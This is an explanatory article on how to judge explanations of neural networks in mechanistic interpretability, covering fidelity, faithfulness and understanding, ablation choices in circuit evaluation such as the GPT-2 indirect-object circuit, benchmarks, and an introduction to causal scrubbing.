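# Judging explanations of AI models: measures of fidelity and measures of understanding

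## Matching a model and knowing why it behaves as it does

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. Engineers choose a training procedure that sets millions or billions of numbers inside a network, rather than writing its rules themselves, so researchers have to find out what those numbers jointly do. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that studies the inside of the network as well as its behaviour. Its explanations include diagrams of parts, short algorithms, smaller models and English sentences. Researchers, developers and auditors have to decide whether to believe these explanations. An explanation can fail to match what the network does, or it can match without helping anyone understand why the network does it.

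### Four explanations of one small network

Suppose a network is trained to add hours on a twelve-hour clock. It takes two whole numbers from 0 to 11 and should output their sum, wrapping around to 0 at 12, so that 9 and 5 give 2. It answers 142 of the 144 possible pairs correctly and gets two wrong, 10 with 11 and 11 with 11. It computes each answer by turning the two numbers into angles, adding the angles and converting the result to an hour.

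Four people offer explanations of the network. The first provides an exact copy of it, the second a table of all 144 outputs, and the third a description of the angles. The fourth says that the network adds the two numbers, which sounds natural but is wrong whenever the sum is greater than 11.

| Explanation | Pairs on which it gives the network's output | What its holder can say in advance about an untried condition |
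|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 144 of 144 | Nothing, until someone runs the copy |
| Table of outputs | 144 of 144 | Nothing |
| "It adds the angles" | 142 of 144 (98.6%) | Usually the right answer |
| "It adds the numbers" | 78 of 144 (54%) | Often a wrong answer, with confidence |

The copy and the table match the network equally well, and better than the angle rule does, but someone can learn far more from the angle rule. If an engineer turns one of the two angles inside the network by 30 degrees, someone who knows the angle rule expects the answer to move by one hour. The table has no row for this case. Making the same change in the copy would give the right result, but the engineer could already get that from the original network. The angle rule is still incomplete because it doesn't explain the two errors.

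A table may be enough for a system with 144 possible inputs, but real systems accept far too many inputs to list. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the error easy to explain and predict. This finding explains only one weakness, not CLIP as a whole, but it also applies to labels that nobody had yet tried.

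### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple curve or threshold before passing them on. The activations of a part of the network are the numbers it outputs while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A language model's loss is high when it gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next.

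Most work on explaining language models concerns transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer processes text as a sequence of short pieces and keeps a list of numbers at each position in the sequence. The parts of the model add their outputs to this list one after another. Attention heads are the parts that carry information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each position it can draw on, takes the weighted sum of the information there, and adds the result to the list. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can replace one of them and observe what changes, which is called ablation.

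*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of a network's full computational graph, meaning some of the network's parts and the connections that carry information between them. In the dial network, a circuit might consist of the head that combines the two angles and the layer that reads off the hour.

The last term is the input distribution, meaning which inputs a test uses and how often each one occurs. If a tester tries the dial network only on numbers from 0 to 5, no sum passes 11, and "it adds the numbers" matches on all 36 pairs. The same wrong rule scores 54% or 100% depending on a choice that has nothing to do with the rule. For an explanation E that gives definite answers, one can write its score against a model M on a distribution D as

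$$\text{fidelity}(E, M; D) = P_{x \sim D}\,[E(x) = M(x)]$$

and the D matters as much as the E.

### The same outputs by different steps

Two procedures are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input considered, whatever steps they take. Quicksort and mergesort are a standard example. Quicksort picks one item, puts smaller items on its left and larger ones on its right, then repeats this on each side. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the two. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) treats them as different algorithms that compute a single function, "sort". The finished lists are identical, but the intermediate lists differ. Quicksort has small items on the left and large ones on the right after its first pass, while mergesort has two sorted halves before its last merge.

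*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) calls extensional equivalence the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, because infinitely many algorithms agree with any given one over a finite set of inputs. Different algorithms for the same task also occur in trained networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, which is the dial task with any fixed number of hours. Small changes to the training settings or starting weights led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms from the same data. Some used a "Clock" procedure that earlier researchers had described, others used a less intuitive one that the team named "Pizza", and some ran several procedures in parallel. An explanation in terms of angles could therefore be right about one network and wrong about another that also adds correctly.

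*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats the decision about when two programs' steps count as different as subjective. At one extreme, every program is its own algorithm, and at the other, all programs with the same outputs are one algorithm. Networks raise the same difficulty. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can describe one circuit by how attention routes information or by the algebra of its weight matrices, depending on what they want. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proposes that a network has an algorithm only if there is a description of it far more compact than its weights. The claim that an explanation has the right steps means little until the researcher specifies the level of description.

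### What "faithful" means

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties of explanations that many earlier papers had conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

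An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight is false by design. They also argue that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation looks, because people who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility is better seen as an incentive of the explainer than as a property of the explanation, and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

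Jacovi and Goldberg collected the assumptions behind existing methods of testing faithfulness. One, which they listed without endorsing, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The sorting example shows that different processes can produce the same predictions, so matching outputs cannot by themselves confirm an explanation. If the outputs differ, however, the explanation's steps cannot be exactly the model's steps. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so it is easy to refute by this strict standard; two mismatches among 144 pairs are enough to refute the angle rule. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, stated for a particular task or region of inputs.

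Many papers on circuits use "faithfulness" in another sense, to mean that a circuit recovers the model's performance on a chosen dataset, and they count such a circuit as a success. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this behavioural faithfulness and cite as their example a 2023 paper by Kevin Wang and colleagues on a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small. Barez and colleagues use "attribution faithfulness" to mean how well a method's importance scores agree with the effects of intervening on the parts it scored.

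Using three separate terms prevents most of the confusion. Fidelity is how closely an explanation, or a model cut down to the parts the explanation names, reproduces the full model's outputs or activations on specified inputs. Mechanistic faithfulness is whether the explanation reaches its results by the same internal steps as the model. Understanding is knowing why the model behaves as it does, well enough to predict what it would do under untested conditions. The exact copy of the dial network has perfect fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness, but having the copy gives its owner no understanding of why the network behaves as it does.

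### Do networks contain explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic faithfulness exactly and call it explanatory faithfulness. Their definition applies to an explanation E that is detailed enough to run and so produces its own activations sᵢ at each layer i. E is explanatorily faithful to a model M over a distribution D to the extent that, for inputs from D, sᵢ closely matches M's activations xᵢ at every layer. Behavioural faithfulness compares only the final outputs.

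The definition assumes that there is something to match, which they call the ur-explanation. This is an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it learned. They reason that a network which does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities from its training data, and that its internal steps, which use those regularities, already amount to an explanation that researchers can extract. They support this with the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. They apply the argument first to networks, as theories of the world, and then to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts the activations layer by layer, and interventions on those activations have the expected effects, its success is unlikely to be a coincidence.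 They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

They concede that some networks memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", and that the statistical tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to establish a match. They also concede that they give no argument for the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their name for the conjecture that people can understand what matters in a network.

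The strongest objection concerns the matching itself. The angle rule is about angles and the network holds lists of numbers, so somebody has to supply a map from one to the other. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if that map can be as complicated as one likes. They used a standard test, the interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on two inputs.
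2. Use the map to find the portion of the activations that supposedly holds one variable of the algorithm.
3. Move that portion from the second run into the first.
4. Check whether the output changes as the algorithm would have it.

"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm. One experiment fitted maps to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the maps matched the models to an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy.

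This weakens the second use of the no-miracles argument, which needs a close match to be surprising when the explanation is false. If the map can be fitted freely, such a match is unsurprising. Allowing only linear maps blocks the proof, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found counterexamples. Sutter and colleagues did find that simpler maps sufficed as training went on, so the complexity of the map carries some information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) answers that a true claim about which algorithm a network implements need not explain much, and ties good explanation to generalisation. That reply seems right, and it means that support for an explanation has to come from its predictions on new cases rather than from the match.

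The idea that only one explanation fits a given network looks weaker still. In 2023, researchers published a detailed account of networks trained on group operations (rules for combining things such as rotations or shuffles). A second team judged it incomplete in 2024 and proposed another. A third team then found both incomplete and offered a framework that covers them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits and several algorithms can fit one network. Some critics go further. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, blames the field's lack of results on "a flawed foundational assumption".

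A modest version of the claim still holds. Every network carries out a definite calculation, so an explanation can get the steps right or wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the full record of that calculation on a given input is always available, and is even a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but they do not think it is a good explanation. In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they say a good explanation should also be simple, fruitful and hard to vary. Whether a given model has a readable explanation, and whether it has only one, still has to be shown case by case.

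### Why judges need proxies, and how proxies fail

A researcher can read every activation in a network exactly, but the activations don't show which of several descriptions the network carries out or whether a person understands it. People therefore measure proxies, such as the share of outputs matched, the length of a description, or the number of correct predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that proxies for faithfulness rest on different assumptions and that the conclusions drawn from them can vary across tasks and models.

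A proxy may also stop working once people try to raise their scores on it. Comprehensiveness, a common score for explanations that highlight words, measures how far the model's confidence drops when the tester deletes those words. In an example from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), confidence in a verdict on a film review falls from 0.7 to 0.4, a score of 0.3. But the score depends on how the model behaves on text with words deleted, which it would never receive in use. Lowering the model's confidence on that text to 0.1 would double the score to 0.6 without changing the explanation. The researchers built a simple wrapper around existing models that exploits this weakness, and it brought scores close to the best possible while leaving predictions and explanations on the test set identical.

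This can happen without anyone cheating. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how a valid score can "wear off". Researchers check that a score tracks quality in one set of systems, but developers then build new systems to do well on it, and the check no longer applies to the systems in use. A high score therefore deserves less trust if the method was tuned on that score.

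### An order of work

A judge should first establish which model, behaviour, inputs and level of description the claim covers. Barez and colleagues give a useful example of how to word this. Someone who has examined only the connections with the top 10% of importance scores should say so, rather than claim that "no deception circuit exists".

Fidelity comes next, because it is comparatively easy to measure and can eliminate an explanation early. Then the judge has to check whether a wrong explanation would also have passed the test. For example, the wrong explanation "it adds the numbers" would have passed a test that used only numbers from 0 to 5. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of parts of the same size, which identifies some tests that almost anything can pass.

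Understanding is worth measuring only then, under conditions that were not used to find the explanation. For the dial network, that means asking for a prediction of the answer before turning an angle.

Last, the judge decides what the result can be used to justify. The angle rule would justify relying on the dial network for whole numbers from 0 to 11, except for two pairs that the rule doesn't explain. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, usually needs a claim about untested inputs, and a high fidelity score on tested inputs is only initial evidence for that claim.

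## Measuring fidelity by switching off parts of the model

A circuit is only a list of parts and connections, so it has no outputs of its own to compare with the model's. Researchers measure its fidelity by running the model with everything outside the circuit ablated:

1. Name the parts that make up the circuit and, if possible, the connections between them and the text positions where they matter.
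2. Choose prompts that call for the behaviour.
3. Run the model on the prompts, replacing the activations of everything outside the circuit.
4. Compare the outputs with those of the untouched model.

If the outputs barely change, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour under that kind of replacement. Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because later layers still need input from the parts that are switched off, and someone has to choose those values.

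### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied example concerns GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object.

The team measured performance by logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that a language model gives to each possible next word before it turns them into probabilities, and the logit difference is Mary's score minus John's. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

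The circuit has 26 heads and works in three main steps. "Duplicate token heads" detect that John has already appeared. "S-inhibition heads" use this signal to turn later attention away from John. "Name mover heads" then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The other heads support these steps, except for two that make the right answer less likely.

Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left all the MLP layers, which process each position separately, in place. Knocking out every MLP layer after the first makes the model unable to do the task, so any score for the circuit reflects 26 heads plus a large, unexplained part of the network.

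### What to put in place of an activation

| Ablation | What replaces the activation | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The model can do the task with no output at all from the ablated parts |
| Mean | The part's average over a reference set of prompts | The task does not depend on how the ablated parts vary within that set |
| Noise | Activations computed after adding random numbers to the input's representation | The task survives a partial loss of information in these parts |
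| Resample | The activation the same part had on another prompt | The task does not depend on which prompt the ablated parts are processing |

Suppose a head outputs 9, 10 or 11, depending on the prompt, and a later layer subtracts 10 before using the result. Zero ablation sets the head's output to 0, so the later layer uses −10. This is far outside its normal range, and the model's output may collapse even if the head's information was irrelevant. With mean ablation, the layer uses 0. With resampling, it uses −1, 0 or 1, which are all normal values, though perhaps wrong for this prompt.

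Mean ablation and resampling therefore leave in place whatever is constant across the reference prompts, so the choice of those prompts matters a lot. Wang and colleagues averaged over "ABC" prompts, which have three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Every indirect-object prompt repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. The ABC averages removed that information but kept the grammar and the expectation of a name.

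In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation if that decision is taken as given. A commenter on their blog post of the same title pointed out that mean ablation would also remove the expectation of a name if the average were taken over ordinary web text. Miller et al. agreed that their wording had been imprecise. A description of mean ablation is incomplete without the reference set used for the average.

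### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can damage performance. Deletion removes information that the model needed, and only this kind of damage shows that the part mattered. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

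Replacing a part's output with its average can also spoof the later layers. The dial network from the clock example represents hours as positions on a circle. The average of the twelve evenly spaced positions is the centre of the circle, which represents no hour and which the later layers have never had to process.

Li and Janson's remedy is to search for the constant that does the least harm. For a part A of a model M on a task with prompts X, they replace A's activation on every prompt with

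$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\,\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X, a),\, M(X))\big]$$

where M_A(X, a) is the model's output with A fixed at a, and the loss measures the distance from the untouched model's output. They find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

They also prove that no other replacement that ignores the prompt does less damage on average than the optimal constant. Zero and mean ablation insert a constant, and the optimal constant is by definition at least as good. Resampling inserts a randomly drawn value, so its expected loss is an average of the losses for many constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of those losses. Any extra damage from these methods must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than their replacements do.

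The extra damage was large on the indirect-object task. For the median part of GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. So about two thirds of a typical part's importance, as measured by mean ablation, was due to spoofing.

The method scores circuits generously, sometimes too generously, because a fitted constant can encode the task even though it is the same for every prompt. If the answer were "Mary" in nine prompts out of ten, a constant that always pushed the model towards "Mary" would produce a high score that was wrongly credited to the circuit. Random names prevent this on the indirect-object task. On other tasks, a judge should check how varied the answers are and whether the researchers fitted the constants on separate prompts.

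Li and Janson also offer a weaker argument for optimal ablation. Under the other ablations, a search algorithm found indirect-object circuits that were smaller than Wang and colleagues' hand-made circuit and had 84–85% lower loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the hand-made one by only 29%. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation because the hand-made circuit rests on a thorough study of the model. Their argument assumes that the hand-made circuit is nearly right, which an ablation score should help to establish.

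### Three criteria for a circuit

L(C) is the average logit difference when only circuit C runs normally, and L(M) is the average logit difference for the full model. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria.

Faithfulness, another name for fidelity, means that the gap |L(M) − L(C)| between the full model M and the circuit C is small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score of 3.56.

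Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still agree when both lose the same parts. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap

$$|L(C \setminus K) - L(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose a model runs two identical mechanisms side by side and needs only one of them. A circuit that contains one mechanism has perfect fidelity. Remove that mechanism from both, though, and the circuit has nothing left while the model carries on with the other.

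Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They found eight of these backup heads and included them in the circuit. Checking every subset of 26 heads is infeasible, so they tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search to maximize the gap. The gaps were small for random subsets and whole classes, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

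Minimality asks whether every head v earns its place. For each one there should be some set K of other heads whose removal makes v matter, so that

$$|L(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - L(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original difference, which is a low bar.

The same paper shows why the first criterion needs the other two. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, had a gap of only 0.1, which on fidelity alone is better than the fuller circuit's 0.46. But knocking out random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

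Backup heads are hard to find by ablating one head at a time, since they do little until other heads fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by their effect when other heads are ablated too. On a scale where 1 means every backup head ranks above every non-backup head and 0.5 is chance, this ranking scored 0.941 to 0.974 across zero, mean, resample and random-noise replacement. Ranking by single ablations scored 0.603 to 0.753. In this case, whether other heads were also ablated affected the score more than the choice of replacement value did.

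### What happened to the 87%

Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit, changing the test but not the circuit. They list six choices that define an ablation. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each made a different set of choices.

| Choice | Some of the options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLPs, neurons | Attention heads |
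| Component | Nodes (whole parts), edges (single connections), paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Value | Zero, noise, mean, resample | Mean over ABC prompts |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a normal run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

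What counts as a good result depends on which components are changed and whether they are ablated or restored. Ablating the circuit should destroy the performance, while ablating everything else should preserve it. Restoring the circuit's activations in a run on a corrupted prompt should bring the performance back, but this test is more lenient because the restored signal can also travel through connections that the circuit leaves out.

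To score a single prompt x, take d_M(x), the full model's logit difference, and d_C(x), the difference that remains after ablation. Then

$$\text{logit difference recovered}(x) = \frac{d_C(x)}{d_M(x)} \times 100\%$$

A score of 100% means the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the model does. A score above 100% means it favours that name more strongly than the model does, and a score below zero means it favours the wrong name.

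Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating nodes. A node test keeps every connection between two heads in the circuit, including connections that the circuit does not list. When Miller and colleagues also ablated the unlisted connections, the average rose to nearly 150%, meaning that the ablated model favoured the right name far more strongly than GPT-2 does. This version of the test best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit.

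Replacing means with resampled activations lowered the scores, though the drop was statistically significant only for nodes, not for edges. Ablating at every token position, rather than only where the circuit permits, consistently lowered them. The score also rose with the number of ABC prompts used to compute each average, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the published 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that averages over so few prompts still contain traces of particular wrong names.

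Two other published circuits were just as sensitive to how parts were switched off. One fills in argument names in a Python function's documentation. When its discoverers resampled nodes, the circuit picked the right name on 58% of prompts, against 56% for the full model. Resampling edges instead made it look much worse, and averaging them made it look better.

The averages also hide wide variation between prompts. For the indirect-object circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored above 10,000%. Sentences that name Mary before John scored systematically lower than sentences that name John first. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which circuit and model differ most. The indirect-object and Python circuits both failed to behave like the full model on some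 ordinary prompts from their own tasks. A circuit may be right on average because its errors cancel out.

### Two ways to take an average

Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. One can average first and then divide:

$$\frac{(3 + 2)/2}{(4 + 1)/2} = \frac{2.5}{2.5} = 100\%$$

or divide first and then average:

$$\frac{3/4 + 2/1}{2} = \frac{75\% + 200\%}{2} = 137.5\%$$

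Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues consider dividing first more natural, and doing so gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

Either figure can mislead by itself. The circuit was wrong about both prompts despite the score of 100%. The 137.5% depends heavily on the prompt where the model itself had only a slight preference. If the model's difference there had been 0.01 rather than 1, that prompt would have scored 20,000% and dominated the average, which explains how a few prompts can reach such absurd values. Averaging first can also produce extreme scores when the model gets some prompts wrong. With model differences of 1 and −0.9, the denominator is their average, 0.05, so a circuit that gives 1 on both prompts scores 2,000%. If a paper shows the scores of individual prompts, or at least their range, readers don't have to rely on either average.

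### When the right circuit depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues checked whether all these tests imperfectly measure a single correct circuit. They used models whose algorithm they knew in advance, because a compiler had turned a short program directly into the weights. One of these models reads a string of letters and outputs, for each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For y, x, z, x, w it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

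In this model, an attention head in the second layer uses a connection from the input only to get each letter's position in the string. The positions are the same in every string, so resampling puts back the same position information and the output does not change. The resampling test therefore excludes the connection from the circuit, but the zero ablation test includes it, because erasing the positions breaks the model.

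Both answers are correct, but they differ on whether working out the positions is part of the task. An earlier evaluation by Arthur Conmy and colleagues mixed the two methods, using zero ablation to define the correct circuit and resampling to search for it, and three search algorithms appeared to do fairly badly. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and ablated edges throughout, all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

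### Benchmarks and circuit discovery since 2025

Most of these results concern a 2019 model and circuits that people found by hand. Algorithms now do most of the searching, and benchmarks fix many of the choices that earlier researchers made for themselves. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition built on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB. It supplies the models, the prompts and a fixed counterfactual for each prompt, meaning a matched prompt with a different answer whose activations serve as replacements. Its score is

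$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same formula with mean ablation.

The zero point of this scale differs from that of logit difference recovered. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the fully ablated model, which now answers the counterfactual prompt, has −4. A circuit with a difference of 0 favors neither answer. It scores 0% on logit difference recovered and 50% on the MIB formula. The fully ablated model's performance can also depend heavily on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues retested another circuit, which recalls which of three sports a player is known for. The model is right about a third of the time with everything mean-ablated, but never with everything resampled, because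 the replacement always comes from a player of a different sport.

MIB scores each method at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and summarises the results in two ways. One rewards circuits for performing the task well, even when they outperform the model. The other, which is the one needed to judge an explanation, measures the distance from the model's own behaviour, where 0 is perfect and overshooting counts as an error. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, random circuits have a distance of 0.75 and the best methods reach 0.02, so this task no longer separates good methods well. On difficult school science questions in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the best entry in Arad and colleagues' results still has a distance of 0.18.

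It still matters whether a circuit is found and tested with the same ablation. EAP, a method that estimates the effect of each connection from gradients instead of ablating it, reached a distance of 0.03 on the GPT-2 task when it used counterfactual activations, as the benchmark's test does. The distance was 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. A circuit found under one ablation can therefore look bad under another, so these figures do not show that optimal ablation finds bad circuits.

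In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also returned to the difference between nodes and edges. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they tested the circuits with all the outgoing connections of each included part, rather than only the selected ones. In the indirect-object case, the extra connections had lowered the score. In both cases, the test with the extra connections measured something other than the circuit the researchers had named.

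Averaging over prompts remains a problem for automated discovery. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the importance of each part varies from prompt to prompt, even when computed exactly, and that small fluctuations can change which parts are included in the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran EAP separately on prompts that name Mary first and prompts that name John first. Circuits found on Mary-first prompts scored −0.12 when tested on Mary-first prompts and 0.20 on John-first ones. Circuits found on John-first prompts scored −0.25 on Mary-first prompts and 0.12 on John-first ones. The scores depended more on the word order in the test prompts than on the order in the prompts used for discovery.

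A more basic worry is that the higher-scoring of two circuits may not be the better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size. Their ablation score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. They judged which circuit was better by how often each gave the right kind of answer on fresh prompts, which for most tasks meant the model's own answer. When both measures used resampling, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs from ordinary language models, depending on which of four discovery methods had found the circuits.

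Those errors were usually small, lowering agreement by one or two percentage points on average. Two different measures of similarity will also sometimes rank nearly tied circuits differently. Zero ablation did much worse. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, with circuits that the team made by swapping parts of a published circuit, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, about as often as random choice would, and its choice was on average 25.5 points worse.

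Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the replaced activations, which change the inputs to the remaining parts. They took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored the model's real activations at some connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking, and did so on fresh prompts too. Because they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, the result shows that replaced activations can cause a wrong ranking, but not how often they do.

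Researchers have responded in different ways. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) is a software library that reports six checks instead of one score, because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces tests on sampled values with proofs that cover whole ranges of inputs and replacement values. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead trains models whose weights are mostly zero. These models needed circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality, and ablating only these smaller circuits severely impaired performance on the tasks. Researchers now often ablate the whole circuit instead of searching over subsets as Wang and colleagues did. This would expose a circuit that contains only one of two identical mechanisms, but it tests only one subset,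 and the large gaps in GPT-2 were found by greedy search.

### What to report with a score

A judge can learn very little from the claim "The circuit recovers 87% of performance" without knowing how the figure was measured. A usable version for the indirect-object circuit would be: "In GPT-2 small, on prompts from 15 sentence templates, the researchers kept 26 heads at stated positions and all MLP layers. They replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages over ABC prompts from the same template. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of its original value. A score of 0% would mean no preference between the names. The researchers averaged the logit differences before dividing."

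A judge would still want to know the number of prompts behind each average, the range of scores across test prompts, and the score with only the listed connections intact. The researchers should also report whether they used the same prompts and ablation to find the circuit as to test it, and how a random circuit of equal size scores. If they tried several ablations, they should report all the results.

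Even a complete report of this kind shows only which parts are enough, not what they do. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models, then ablated each circuit and tested the model on every task. With the most common discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. Many of these parts matter for nearly everything the model does, so learning that one of them is necessary for addition reveals little about how the model adds. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next.

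Wang and colleagues needed separate evidence for the functions they assigned to their heads, because the circuit would still have scored 87% if they had swapped the labels of the duplicate token heads and the name mover heads. To support the label "name mover", they checked what these heads write when they attend to a name. The name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also designed prompts that should confuse the model if it detects repeated names. Adding a sentence that mentions Mary again made GPT-2 favour the wrong name 23% of the time, while an extra mention of John did so only 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such prompts without the circuit. Causal scrubbing, a recursive form of resampling, includes the claimed function of each part in the ablation test.

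## Testing a whole explanation with causal scrubbing

The method comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a series of posts by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A researcher writes down what each part of the model supposedly computes. The algorithm then replaces each part's activation with the same part's activation on a different input, chosen so that the supposed computation would give the same result. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

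### Writing an explanation as a hypothesis

A hypothesis has three components. The first is the model's computational graph, in which each node is a calculation and each arrow carries a result to the next calculation. The second is the interpretation graph, which is simpler and whose nodes compute features that a person can name. The third is a mapping that assigns each interpretation node to a different model node. The model must have an arrow wherever the interpretation has one, and any model node without a counterpart in the interpretation counts as unimportant.

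Researchers can redraw the model's graph to suit the hypothesis, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the new graph gives the same output as the old one for every input.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that takes three numbers and answers True or False:

| Node in the model | What the node computes, under the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| A | Whether the first number exceeds 3 |
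| B | Whether the second number exceeds 3 |
| C | Nothing that matters |
| D | Whether at least one of A and B is true (their OR) |

The mapping doesn't specify which activation stands for "true", so the test only requires that if two inputs give a node the same feature value, the node's activations on those inputs are interchangeable.

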